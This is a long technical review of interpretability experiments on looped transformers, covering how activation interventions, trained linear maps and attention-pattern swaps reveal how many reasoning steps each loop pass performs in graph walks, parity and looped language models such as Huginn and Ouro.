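Each of these maps was trained for a single pass, so some decline is expected, but training for repeated use only postpones it. In twelve networks for eight-node graphs, Wu, Hu and Zhang applied one map before every pass and trained it on the correct node after each of 16 passes. On unseen cycles, its accuracy is 97.4% over passes 9 to 16 and 35.1% over passes 17 to 32. The map and the block together make one hop on the states they were fitted to, but the same update works less well on the states they return.

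### Changing where an attention head reads

To find out how the altered state changes the next pass, Wu, Hu and Zhang swapped attention patterns and head outputs between runs, as in the earlier example with nodes A to E. A head's output is αV, where the pattern α sets how much weight each position gets and V contains the values at those positions.

The table shows the example in these terms, with the edge out of A at position 1 in both prompts and the edge out of C at position 2.

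| | Current node | Position 1 | Position 2 | Pattern α | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | C | not used | C → D | (0, 1) | D |
| Receiver | A | A → B | C → E | (1, 0) | B |

With the donor's pattern, the receiver reads E from its own prompt. With the donor's output, it gets D.

In this test, both runs use the one-hop map, and each swap affects a single head in the second layer, at the answer position. Averaged over three networks, the pattern swap gives E in 77.8% of cases and the output swap gives D in 80.9%.

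E is a composed answer for a single hop, because the donor supplies the current node and the receiver supplies the edge. Such answers were rare in the permutation models of Sesodia and colleagues. One difference is that Wu, Hu and Zhang aligned the prompts. They also kept only pairs in which the output head gave the right node before and after the controlled pass, so the prediction did not depend on an assumed step assignment.

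#### Switching between one hop and two

The next test continues two runs from the same prompt and the same state h(6), one with the one-hop map and the other with the two-hop map, so both runs have the same edges and current node. Wu, Hu and Zhang swapped the second-layer attention patterns of all heads at all positions between the runs, while each run kept its own values.

With the two-hop run's patterns, the one-hop run gives the two-hop answer in 65.9% of cases, up from 0.1%. One-hop answers rise from 0.5% to 78.5% when the two-hop run receives the one-hop run's patterns. These figures are again averages over three networks. In seed 6 alone, the shares are only 45.4% and 60.9%, so much of the difference between its two runs must lie outside these patterns.

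A block with two layers could make two hops in one pass in at least two ways. The first layer might find the successor, and the second might then look up that node's edge. The second layer would then attend to different edges in the two runs, so exchanging its attention patterns between the runs should switch the answer. Alternatively, the first layer could rewrite every edge to lead two nodes ahead, as in repeated squaring. The second layer would then attend to the same place in both runs and retrieve different values, so exchanging the patterns would change nothing. The observed switching fits two successive lookups better. A probe for the successor at the answer position, between the two layers, would test this more directly.

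Two lookups per pass might also explain why some networks are still at the start node after their first pass and then advance by two. The source and destination of an edge are separate tokens in the prompt, and these networks may need the first pass to connect them.

### Letter passing in a language model

Wu, Hu and Zhang repeated the attention tests on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. The prompt contains ten shuffled sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", and the question is who has the letter after a given number of steps. They fine-tuned the model on questions of one to four steps, using four passes and a loss on the final answer. They then froze the model and trained a linear map, applied before passes 2 to 4, on questions of one to eight steps.

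All the attention tests use eight-step questions. The model answers 251 of 256 correctly with the map and none without it. Wu, Hu and Zhang also ran the model without the map but copied in the attention patterns from the run with the map, at sixteen selected heads in the fourth pass. The model then answered 248 correctly. It got none right when the patterns copied into those heads in the fourth pass came from the second pass. The same happened with patterns from an unrelated graph, patterns at other heads, and values without patterns.

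So the patterns that produce the answer are specific to the fourth pass. This is expected of a walk, because an earlier pass should attend to an earlier sentence. But the score of zero shows little about the schedule, since the model without the map also scores zero and a wrong pattern cannot lower that score.

Another test uses a model that answers correctly. The donor's and receiver's graphs agree on the first seven steps from the donor's starting person and differ on the eighth. The receiver's run gives the expected new answer in 182 of 256 cases when it uses the donor's patterns from the fourth pass. With patterns from the wrong pass, it never gives that answer and keeps its original one in 137 cases. Because only the last step differs, the prediction doesn't depend on how the model distributes the first seven steps over its passes, so the test can't reveal that distribution.

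### Adding losses on the intermediate hops

The speeds in these networks arose without any loss on intermediate results. To test the effect of such a loss, Wu, Hu and Zhang trained five pairs of eight-pass networks on ten-node graphs. Both networks in a pair start from the same weights and see the same prompts, all of which require eight hops. One network has a loss only on the output after pass 8 (final-only training). The other also has a loss after each of passes 1 to 7, where the target is the node reached after that many hops (stepwise training).

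They then ran a ninth pass, with and without maps trained to make it stay at the answer or go one or two hops further. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the pass does each of these.

| Training | Map | Stay | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-only | None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise | None | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Final-only | One per target | 100 | 66.5 | 50.5 |
| Stepwise | One per target | 100 | 100 | 13.2 |

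Without a map, the final-only networks keep their answer and the stepwise networks move past it. Stepwise training produced networks that follow the next edge on every pass and have no rule for stopping. They never needed one, because every prompt requires exactly as many hops as there are passes. The final-only networks have learned a state that keeps the answer for at least one further pass.

Two of the 100% scores with a map require almost nothing from it, because the map starts as the identity. With the map unchanged, a final-only network stays and a stepwise network makes one hop. The two-hop scores are more informative, and on these the map succeeds more often with the final-only network in all five pairs, although the gap varies widely. The content of the intermediate targets may not be the only cause of this gap, because the additional losses make the total loss and its gradients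 larger, and Wu, Hu and Zhang did not correct for this.

#### Deleting pairs of words

They made a similar comparison with Ouro. The task is to repeatedly delete the leftmost pair of neighbouring antonyms from a list of words, and to name the pair that a given deletion removes. In "hot near far cold open closed", the first deletion removes "near far". This brings "hot" and "cold" together, so the second deletion removes them.

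Both versions train with four passes on deletions 1 to 4. The stepwise version outputs one deletion per pass, as its losses require. The final-only version already answers 255 of 256 questions correctly after pass 3, including 63 of 64 about the fourth deletion, so it doesn't use one pass per deletion.

Wu, Hu and Zhang then fitted a map to each frozen version, using deletions 1 to 8. On deletions 5 to 8, both versions score zero without their maps. With them, the final-only version gets 98.0% right and the stepwise version gets 7.8%.

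The contrast is much larger than for graph walks, but the comparison is less controlled. The final-only version trained on questions about a particular deletion, and the test questions are worded the same way. The stepwise version always trained on requests for four deletions and had to give the current one after each pass. It may fail because it never learned to use the number in the question. The comparison also uses only one trained model of each kind.

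### Whether the map selects a computation that the network has learned

Wu, Hu and Zhang conclude that the map selects among computations the frozen network has already learned and does not create new ones. If so, their experiments would show what the network's passes do on their own. But the map is trained on the desired answers, so its success could partly reflect what training can extract from the block.

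The map doesn't produce the answers on its own. Applying the output head directly after the second map in a mixed sequence, before the block has run, gives the target in under 1% of cases, compared with 79% after the block.

They obtained a similar result by looping all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model they had adapted to counting and arithmetic tasks. On requests for five to eight updates, four more rounds of the map and model together give 89.7% correct answers, compared with 28.6% for four more rounds of the model alone and 31.3% for four more of the map alone.

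The attention results for graph walks have a selection problem, however. Wu, Hu and Zhang chose the three networks they tested because the networks' readouts advance by one node on some passes and by two on others. Networks like these are the most likely to have both kinds of hop available. Wu, Hu and Zhang did choose two of the three, the ones they added to seed 6, before running the attention tests.

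Their results for repeated maps cover five six-pass networks, including some that don't show both speeds. The table shows these results alongside how far each network advances without a map.

| Seed | Nodes advanced on passes 2 to 6 | One-hop map used twice | Two-hop map used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 22.8% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 17.7% | 84.6% |
| 7 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 19.8% | 91.7% |
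| 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 93.6% | 68.0% |
| 4 | Irregular | 83.2% | 28.8% |

In the three networks that advance two nodes at a time, the two-hop map works well and the one-hop map mostly fails. If the map could build any transition it was trained for, the one-hop map should work almost as well as the two-hop map. Both maps work reasonably well in the only network here that shows both speeds. This pattern is the best evidence for the claim, although it rests on five networks.

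The stepwise networks in the matched pairs are a partial counterexample. They have learned to advance at every pass, but a map can make them stay in 100% of cases. They may still be using their ordinary hop to do this. If the state retains the previous node, as it does in the permutation models, the map could make that node current again, and the block would then hop from there back to the answer. Swapping attention patterns could test this, but all published pattern swaps involve one-hop or two-hop maps.

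#### What an untrained block can do

An untrained block would be a useful control. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial weights and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. With a width of 1,024, these networks solve several tasks perfectly, including finding a marker in a list and outputting the value that follows it, which is close to looking up an edge. Training only the input embeddings is enough for this task.

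So a trained input can make a block perform lookups that its weights were never trained to do. The maps for graph walks have less freedom than a full set of embeddings, and the networks are narrower (width 256). At a width of 16, the random networks of Zhong and Andreas find the right value in only 7.5% of cases. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained block of width 256, with a newly trained output head, would show how much of the 99.6% and 98.2% requires a trained block. The low two-hop scores of the stepwise networks already suggest that the map can't obtain every transition from every block.

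A map may also use a route that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing part of a state can have the expected effect on the output by activating an otherwise dormant pathway. The training objective can make this worse. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that learn which part of a state to copy from a donor. If the objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. Changing only the objective, so that it targets the effect the network itself produces, removes most of the excess.

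Wu, Hu and Zhang's maps don't copy anything from a donor, but their objective, cross-entropy on the desired node, is a kind that rewards larger effects. Every pattern swap includes at least one run with a map, so the swaps show how controlled passes work. The choice between one hop and two may be made differently in the network's ordinary passes.

Tanyel and Ayvaz copy a whole state without any training as their reference, and seed 6 offers a similar reference for the maps. Without a map, this network usually advances two nodes on pass 2 and one on pass 5. An analyst could choose two walks through the same graph so that the donor's current node before pass 2 is the receiver's current node before pass 5. The analyst would then copy the donor's state at the answer position before pass 2 into the receiver just before pass 5. If the receiver then advances two nodes, the answer position holds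 the information that sets the speed. If it still advances one, the speed depends on the positions that hold the edges or the query.

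## Training that ties iterations to steps

Most of the networks described so far learned their schedules from a loss on the final output alone. Training can also push a network towards a particular assignment of steps to iterations. The weakest method runs as many iterations as the algorithm has steps. A stronger method adds a loss on the result of every step, and the strongest applies the loss to the outcomes of interchange interventions.

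### As many passes as bits

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) wanted networks that work on longer inputs than those seen in training. They consider tasks that a program can solve by repeating one operation T(n) times on an input of length n, where a transformer of fixed depth can carry out the operation. For parity, T(n) = n. Their parity program keeps a running answer that starts at 0. Each repetition shifts the bits one place to the right and combines them with the running answer by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1.

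For the input 1101, the bits arrive at the answer position from last to first. After pass k, the running answer there is the parity of the last k bits, which is 1, 1, 0 and 1 for passes 1 to 4. The program's steps therefore match the passes one to one.

The trained networks run n passes on n bits, with a loss only after the last pass. Fan and colleagues expect the block to learn reusable steps because training also includes shorter inputs, where the loss applies after fewer passes. Though networks trained on up to 20 bits remain nearly perfect beyond 40, a loss after three passes on a three-bit input still doesn't directly constrain the state after three passes on a ten-bit input.

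Parity does not require n passes either, because it has constant-depth shortcuts. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) constructs one with three layers, although it relies on positional encodings, which the networks of Fan and colleagues lack. The calibration networks of Zhang and colleagues do impose a serial order, because each iteration reveals one token.

One result suggests that the trained networks don't run the written program. After the nth pass, the program shifts only zeros into the answer position, so its answer stops changing. The trained networks' answers also stop changing for addition and copying, but not for parity, where it matters which pass the output is read from.

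### Readouts that drift away from pass n

Wu, Hu and Zhang trained three parity networks on the same schedule, without input injection, and measured their accuracy at many combinations of input length and pass number. Accurate readouts form bands that repeat every four passes. As inputs get longer, these bands drift away from pass n. The table gives the fitted drift for lengths from 41 to 490. A positive value means the correct readout comes late. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the second.

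| Seed | Drift per 100 bits | Total drift from 41 to 490 bits | Extra bits for a shift of half a pass | Accuracy at pass n, 101 to 500 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.573 | +2.6 passes | 87 | 35% |
| 1 | +1.312 | +5.9 passes | 38 | 44% |
| 2 | −0.961 | −4.3 passes | 52 | 45% |

If the same slopes hold for short inputs, even the largest drift is only a quarter of a pass between 1 and 20 bits, the range of training lengths. A drift that small would hardly affect the training loss. A match between passes and bits that looks exact at 20 bits can therefore be off by several passes at 490 bits.

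A correct output at pass n can also be misleading, because the bands repeat. In seed 1, the drift reaches four passes after about 305 bits. Pass n then lies in an accurate band again, although the network is four passes behind schedule.

Wu, Hu and Zhang also inserted a trained linear map before every pass after the first. In seed 2, the map reduced the drift to −0.183 and raised accuracy at pass n from 45% to 74%. In seed 1, the drift increased to +1.731 and accuracy barely changed. But on inputs of 505 to 1,000 bits, seed 2 was less accurate with the map (36%) than without it (48%).

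### A four-state account of parity

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, approach the timing from the training data. An older method, TracIn, estimates the influence of a training example z on a test example z′ by comparing the gradients of their losses at saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_c η_c ∇ℓ(w_c; z) · ∇ℓ(w_c; z′),

where w_c are the block's weights at checkpoint c and η_c is the learning rate. In a looped network, the second gradient is a sum φ_1 + … + φ_T, with one term for each pass on which the block uses its weights. Keeping the terms separate gives the influence of z on pass t,

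I_t(z, z′) = Σ_c η_c ∇ℓ(w_c; z) · φ_t(w_c; z′),

and the T values add up to the TracIn score. A positive I_t means that training on z moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on z′ through their use on pass t.

These scores measure sensitivity, not when a computation happens. In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, influence grows roughly geometrically towards the last pass, however many passes the model runs. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model may represent its progress through the loop. But the gradient reaches an early pass only through all the later ones, so if each pass shrinks it by a similar factor, the last few passes will dominate even if the model doesn't track its progress.

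For parity, Kaissis and colleagues used the influence scores to form hypotheses and then examined the states. Their network has input injection and a loss at pass n, and it answers all 40-bit test inputs correctly after training on inputs of up to 21 bits. On the alternating input 0101…, influence rises and falls with a period of four passes. At the answer position, states four passes apart have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Kaissis and colleagues grouped these states into four clusters and counted the transitions between them. Apart from a repeat at the start, the clusters follow one another in a single, almost deterministic cycle.

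They then replaced the network's readout with a table, calibrated on alternating inputs, that assigns a parity to each cluster. The table gives the correct parity for all the other alternating inputs they tried and for about 93% of the 40-bit test set. They conclude that looped transformers can implement finite-state algorithms, which move between a few discrete states as they process an input.

The alternating input is a poor choice for deciding which algorithm the network runs. Its running parity is 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on, so a network that reads one bit per pass would show a four-pass cycle. But the parity of the whole input depends only on its length modulo 4, so a network that counted passes in fours would show the same cycle, and the table would still be perfect. The 93% result is better evidence, because inputs of equal length can need different answers, so the final state must depend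 on the bits. But it tests only the final state, and the transitions come from a single input.

#### An algorithm that needs n passes but has no step for each bit

A different algorithm would also fit all of these parity results. This is analysis, not a finding from any of the papers. Suppose the answer position stores an angle. On every pass, attention weights all the bits equally to get the share of ones, and the block turns the angle by that share of a half-turn. With s ones among n bits, each pass adds πs/n, so n passes add πs, or s half-turns. The final angle therefore shows whether s is even or odd. The network needs exactly n passes, even though no pass handles a particular bit.

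On alternating inputs the share is one half, so each pass makes a quarter-turn and the state repeats every four passes. Random inputs also have a share close to one half, so the correct answer returns about every four passes. The angle keeps turning after pass n, which would explain why Fan and colleagues' parity networks don't settle. Two passes before or after the correct one, the answer is reversed. This may be why accuracy at pass n averages below 50% in all three seeds of Wu, Hu and Zhang, although their scoring also counts errors on padding tokens.

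The drift is the strongest evidence for this algorithm. If every turn is 1% too large, the correct answer comes 1% too early, whereas a program that processes one whole bit per pass can't finish 1% early. In seed 2, the best readout near 60 bits comes after pass n − 1. A network that read one bit per pass would still be missing a bit at that point, so it could predict the parity of random bits no better than chance.

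A swap at the answer position would distinguish the two algorithms. If the input has eight bits and the swap happens after pass 4, the stepwise program combines the parity of four donor bits with the parity of the receiver's remaining four bits. The turning network instead adds half the number of ones in the donor to half the number of ones in the receiver.

| Donor | Receiver | Output if one bit per pass | Output if turning |
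|---|---|---|---|
| 00010001 | 00000011 | Odd | Even |
| 00000011 | 00001111 | Even | Odd |

All these inputs have even parity, so an odd output can't be either run's own answer. The predictions for the stepwise program are the same whether it reads from the front or the back.

### Losses on intermediate results

Training with a loss on the result of every step constrains the computation much more than fixing the number of passes does. The CLRS benchmark, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2022 for networks that learn classical algorithms, made this kind of supervision common. It covers 30 algorithmic problems and provides "hints", the correct intermediate states of the algorithm. For bubble sort, a hint gives the current order of the list and the two elements to compare next. The networks apply one shared processor repeatedly, and a decoder predicts the hint at each iteration.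 According to *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (2023), scoring the intermediate states also distinguishes between algorithms that solve the same task.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) note in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* that each hint should be predictable from the previous one in a single round of the processor. Whoever writes the hints therefore matches algorithm steps to rounds one-to-one, and has to divide the algorithm into steps that the network can compute in one round.

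Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared networks trained with and without hints on insertion sort, using lists of 64 elements. The networks output a pointer from each element to its predecessor in the sorted list. After every iteration, they decoded the pointers and counted how many already matched the network's final output. Without hints, almost all of the pointers match within the first iterations, so the network works largely in parallel. With hints, the updates keep some of the sequential order of insertion sort. But the network relates the intermediate pointers poorly to its final output, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may learn the hint sequence as a separate task.

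Networks trained without hints can also perform better, with the best version reaching an F1 score of 98.7% on sorting, compared with 95.2% for the best earlier method. Its training includes a loss that makes the network's states similar for two lists with the same relative order. Any comparison sort takes the same steps on two such lists, so the loss ties the states to the information a sorting algorithm needs without prescribing a schedule.

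#### Why a correct readout may play no part in the next step

Suppose a parity network is trained with a loss after every pass, where the target after pass k is the parity of the first k bits. The network could meet every target by counting the ones among the first k bits from scratch on each pass, using a pass counter to mark where to stop. If an analyst then replaced the parity stored after pass k, the readout at pass k would change, but pass k + 1 would count again and output the correct parity for the patched run's own input.

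Let h(k) be the state after pass k, F one pass of the loop, R the readout, and z_k the result of step k. The loss requires R(h(k)) = z_k in ordinary runs. Now let h′ be a state that contains a result from another run. For the next pass to use that result, R(F(h′)) must follow from R(h′). Ordinary training examples never test this condition.

By default, CLRS networks feed the predicted hint back into the processor, so the readout can affect the next iteration. But the processor also receives its previous hidden state and could use that instead of the hint. Swapping only the fed-back hint would show how much the next iteration depends on it.

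A readout can also miss properties of the state that affect later passes. Wu, Hu and Zhang cite work by Sharma and Vu (2026) showing that a loss on every pass can leave the scale of the state uncontrolled. An output head that first normalises the state gives the same answer for h and 10h, but on the next pass the block adds its results to a vector ten times as large, so they change it proportionally less. They also cite Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) for the point that the training objective shapes both the sequence of states and the information available to intermediate readouts. Wu, Hu and Zhang's own stepwise graph networks, which continued past the answer, are another example.

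### Training on the swaps themselves

Interchange intervention training puts the causal test into the loss. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, choose a variable V of the algorithm and a cell Π(V) of the network, and minimise

Σ_(b,s) Loss(algorithm's output after swapping V, network's output after swapping Π(V)),

where b is the receiver's input and s the donor's. For the permutation walk with a one-to-one assignment, the target for a swap after pass k would be the composed answer with k donor hops. Gradients flow back into both runs, so training also adjusts how the donor run produces a state that the receiver can use.

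Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero, the algorithm with V as its only intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network. The converse doesn't hold, since every swap can work while the loss is above zero. In their small example, a network that computes logical AND correctly on every input passes only 26 of 32 swaps. After one training update it passes all 32, with the loss still above zero.

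They also tested whether losses on intermediate readouts have the same effect. In one task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The readout loss trains classifiers to decode each digit from its own part of the network. The table gives accuracy in percent. New inputs contain digits in positions where they never appeared during training.

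| Training | Answers, training inputs | Answers, new inputs | Swaps, training inputs | Swaps, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| With readout loss | 99.6 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 20.5 |
| With swap loss | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| With swap loss, same variable only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |

The comparison is fairer on training inputs, because networks with standard training or a readout loss get every new input wrong even without a swap. On training inputs, the readout loss raises interchange accuracy by only about half a point, while the swap loss raises it by ten points. Readout losses help more on another task, in which a network follows written commands in a grid world. For commands with new colour combinations, they raise interchange accuracy from 44% to 68%, close to the 71% reached with the swap loss. Readout losses can therefore bring a network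 closer to the intended causal structure, but they don't guarantee it.

#### What swap training would guarantee for a shared block

None of these networks is looped, and no published work appears to have applied interchange intervention training to a looped network. The same loss could easily be used for one. If the loss were zero for swaps after every pass, each stored result would determine the rest of the walk as the algorithm requires. The network could still encode nodes differently on each pass, because these swaps always copy a state to the same pass of another run.

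A variant of the method removes that freedom by also swapping between different variables of the same type. The last row of the table shows that without such swaps, the network fails on new inputs. In a looped network, the analyst would copy the donor's cell after pass j into the receiver after pass k and use r^(H−k)(d^j(s)) as the target, where s is now the donor's start node.

Suppose this loss is zero for all j and k, and both prompts have the same permutation r. Then copying the donor's state from pass j into pass k gives the same output as copying its next state, from pass j + 1, into pass k + 1. Judging by the output, the pass in between advances the node by exactly one hop, whichever pass it is. This is close to the condition for a single repeated update, f(F(h)) = r(f(h)), but it covers only the states and swaps used in training.

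The choice of target also determines where the network can keep its hop count. If the target uses H − k receiver hops, the count must come from outside the copied cell, whereas the target r^(H−j)(d^j(s)) would require the cell to include the count.

The method can't make every step assignment work. When Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer language model, to hold an intermediate result in one of its first few layers, both task and interchange accuracy were lower than when they placed it in layer 6 or later. A looped block may likewise be too shallow for three hops per pass. Even if the loss is near zero over eight passes, small errors can still build up over fifty, as the repeated maps on graph walks showed. But a swap loss would penalise the turning algorithm for parity directly, even on eight-bit inputs, because that algorithm gives the wrong output for both pairs in the table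 of swaps above.

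## Looped language models: learned facts and unknown intermediate steps

In most of the tasks so far, the prompt contained all the edges, group elements or bits that the network had to combine. A language model also has to recall facts from its weights, and for ordinary text nobody can list the intermediate results. With an invented set of facts, an analyst can study this recall and still know every hop.

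### Chains of facts stored in the weights

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on a knowledge graph, a set of entities linked by relations. Each question gives a start entity and a list of relations. In a real-world equivalent, "Imagine, performer, spouse", the first hop leads to John Lennon and the second to Yoko Ono. The loss covers only the final entity. Single facts appear in training as one-hop questions but never in the prompts of longer questions, so the network has to store them.

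In the two-hop experiment, the graph has 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. Training leaves 5% of these facts out of all two-hop questions, and the network must combine them at test time. A four-layer network that runs once always fails, but the same block succeeds if it runs twice. Looping may help because all the network's stored facts are available again on the next pass. In an ordinary eight-layer network, the middle entity becomes readable through the output head only at about layer 7, and the last layers may not hold the fact needed for the second hop.

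To test this causally, Kohli and colleagues corrupted the start entity and the first relation, then restored the original state at the first relation's token, one depth at a time, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. In the looped network, restoring the state after any layer of the first pass helps recover the answer. This is consistent with one hop per pass, but the state after the first layer might contain only the start entity and the relation, not the result of the hop. The restored state also comes from the same question, so the network can't produce an answer that combines hops from two different questions, which could show how many hops the state contains.

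### About two hops per pass

A second experiment measures how many hops fit into a given number of passes. It uses 200 entities and 10 relations, and the block has four layers. Training adds longer questions only when the network reaches 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Passes in training | Longest chain learned | Hops per pass | Layers per hop |
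|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 16 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If these networks followed only one hop per pass, they could not have gone beyond 6, 7 and 8 hops, so the one-to-one assignment is wrong for their longest chains. Using probes, Massoli and colleagues found a similar speed on this kind of task, with one to three new entities per pass.

In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) retrained one of these models from the published recipe and recorded the first pass on which the output head gives the correct answer. The median first correct pass is 1 for one or two hops, 2 for three to five, 3 for six to eight and 4 for nine or ten. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the retrained model uses the same random seed as the original, so the results do not show how much the speed varies between seeds.

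Lam-Muir never found an intermediate entity through the output head, but that result probably applies only to the position that produces the answer. Each token in these models attends only to earlier ones, so the state at the third relation is the same as if the question had ended there. Training on three-hop questions requires the head to output the third entity at that point. In any model that answers short questions correctly, every intermediate entity must therefore be readable at its own relation after the last pass. This gives the task the same form as the prefix products of Zhang and colleagues, whose convergence time could measure when each position settles.

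A network that advances two hops per pass could be doing two lookups in a row, or it could have stored many pairs of relations as single lookups. The second is possible because the graph has only 20,000 two-hop facts (200 entities times 100 pairs of relations), and training includes 15,000 two-hop questions.

The output can also nearly stop changing before the network has the answer. Kohli and colleagues tried a rule that stops the loop when the output probabilities barely change between passes, but it often stopped too early, so they had to add the condition that the network was confident. After the answer appears, further passes eventually reduce its lead over other entities, so the answer is not a fixed point for these networks.

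### A 60-hop question answered from its last few relations

In an earlier version of the graph, networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to answer 80-hop questions well, even with four passes. Dividing hops by passes would give 20 hops per pass, or five per layer.

Kohli and colleagues checked this on one 60-hop question by replacing the state at a single position, after a single layer of a single pass, with the state from another 60-hop question. They repeated this for every position and depth and recorded how much the correct answer's lead changed. Nearly all the large changes came from swaps at the last few relations, so the network was not using most of the chain.

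This works if several entities can lead to the same one. Walks from different starting points then merge, and after enough hops the last relations almost determine where the walk ends. In the revised graph, each relation is a permutation of the entities, so walks never merge and the endpoint depends on every relation. The chain lengths in the table come from this revised graph.

The swaps measure only how much the original answer degrades, so they don't show which pass performs which step. They do show that a speed calculated from hops and passes is meaningless until the analyst knows that the network makes the hops.

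### Decoding sums in Huginn

Ordinary language models learn from text, where the facts and the steps connecting them are mostly unknown. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, therefore used arithmetic, where a question like 2 × 3 + 1 has an obvious intermediate result. They examined Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model. Two layers run once at the start, a block of four layers (R1 to R4) repeats in a loop, and two final layers, called the coda, run once before the output head. The loop starts from random noise and receives the input again on every pass. They used 16 passes and told the model to answer without writing out any steps.

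They decoded the states both by applying the output head directly and by running the coda first. With the output head alone, R1, R2 and R3 give many numbers among the five most likely tokens, but R4 gives almost none and produces words such as "friendships". With the coda, almost all the top tokens from R4 are numbers, while R1 and R2 give almost none. R4 may need a different format because both R1 and the coda receive its output.

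To check whether Huginn computes an intermediate result before the final one, Lu and colleagues selected 67 sums that it answers correctly and whose intermediate and final results are different single digits. If the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7, for example, the token "6" should rise in the ranking before "7" does. Instead, both tokens rise within the first few passes, with the final result ranked higher. In most sums, the intermediate result moves ahead at around pass 6, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

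More passes also do little for accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without written steps, accuracy is 3.1% with 4 passes, 4.9% with 32 and no higher with 256. With written steps, it is at least 24.9%. Lu and colleagues find little evidence of a hidden chain of steps, but they don't rule one out, and they suggest swapping internal states next.

The ranking test uses the token "the" as its baseline, which any digit will outrank once the model expects a number, so a digit that plays no part in the sum would be a better control. Huginn might also do both operations in one pass, since the four-layer blocks of Kohli and colleagues make about two hops per pass. The test could then find no delay between passes even if the model computed 6 before 7. The test also examines only the last token position, and the intermediate result may be stored at an earlier one.

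### Whether the readout or the training hides the steps

Sesodia and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing chain. The first is that Lu and colleagues trained no probes, so they may have missed it. In the permutation networks, the output head reveals every hop in only one seed per budget, while probes find the hops in most seeds. The second is that Huginn draws a new number of passes for every training step and sends gradients back through only the last eight, so it has no single budget to fit its speed to.

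Kohli and colleagues' results limit the second explanation. They also trained a model whose number of passes varied between two and eight from batch to batch, and it learned chains of more than 20 hops, which is longer than any model with a fixed number of passes learned. Varying the number of passes therefore does not prevent a network from combining many facts. It might still make the schedule less regular, and the shortened gradients might also matter. Separating these effects would require training the same model with and without each.

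*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in an early state affects a later state, averages this effect over 1,000 passages of text, and uses the average as a linear map to translate the early state before applying the output head. Wang and Reid tested Ouro-2.6B, which runs a 48-layer block four times, on a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The lens produces words such as "boots" and "footwear" for the first pass and "Italy", which is not in the prompt, for the second. "Italy" looks like an intermediate step, but this is one example, and it shows only that the first step was complete by the second pass.

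When a prompt asks Huginn for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" becomes readable by pass 2 or 3 and stays readable through all 16 passes. The answer still depends on the input that Huginn receives on every pass, so the model is not simply storing it. Wang and Reid replaced that input with the input of a question that differed in one word, and the model gave the new question's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one approached the top rank within about four.

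These tests used only three pairs of questions, but their results are hard to reconcile with each step having a fixed pass number. If a step always happened at pass 2, a question introduced at pass 12 would not go through that step. Huginn seems able to restart the computation whenever the input changes, so an analyst should count passes from the last change of input.

### Cycles with a fixed point for each layer

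If the answer is already in place by pass 3, the remaining passes may do little. Blayney and colleagues examined this in four looped language models: Huginn, Ouro (the 1.4-billion-parameter version), Parcae, and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. They ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value on the last pass. This distance soon becomes small in three of the models, but Ouro's state keeps drifting.

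The three models that settle end in a repeating cycle of states. Suppose that one pass applies layers B₁ to B_k and returns the state X* unchanged. B₁ turns X* into B₁(X*), the remaining layers turn that back into X*, and B₁ produces B₁(X*) again on the next pass. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and the state moves through the same k points on every pass.

A toy block with two layers acting on a single number shows the effect. Layer 1 halves the number and adds 3, and layer 2 halves the result. The starting value is 10.

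| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 8 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.06 | 4 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 2 |

Each row settles, but reading the layers in the order they run gives the sequence 8, 4, 5, 2.5, 4.25 and 2.13, which keeps going up and down. An analyst could mistake this for a result that the network keeps computing and discarding. The large, regular oscillations that Lu and colleagues saw across Huginn's layers have the same form. For their ranking test, they avoided the problem by reading only R3 with the output head and only R4 with the coda.

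### Comparing states at the same layer

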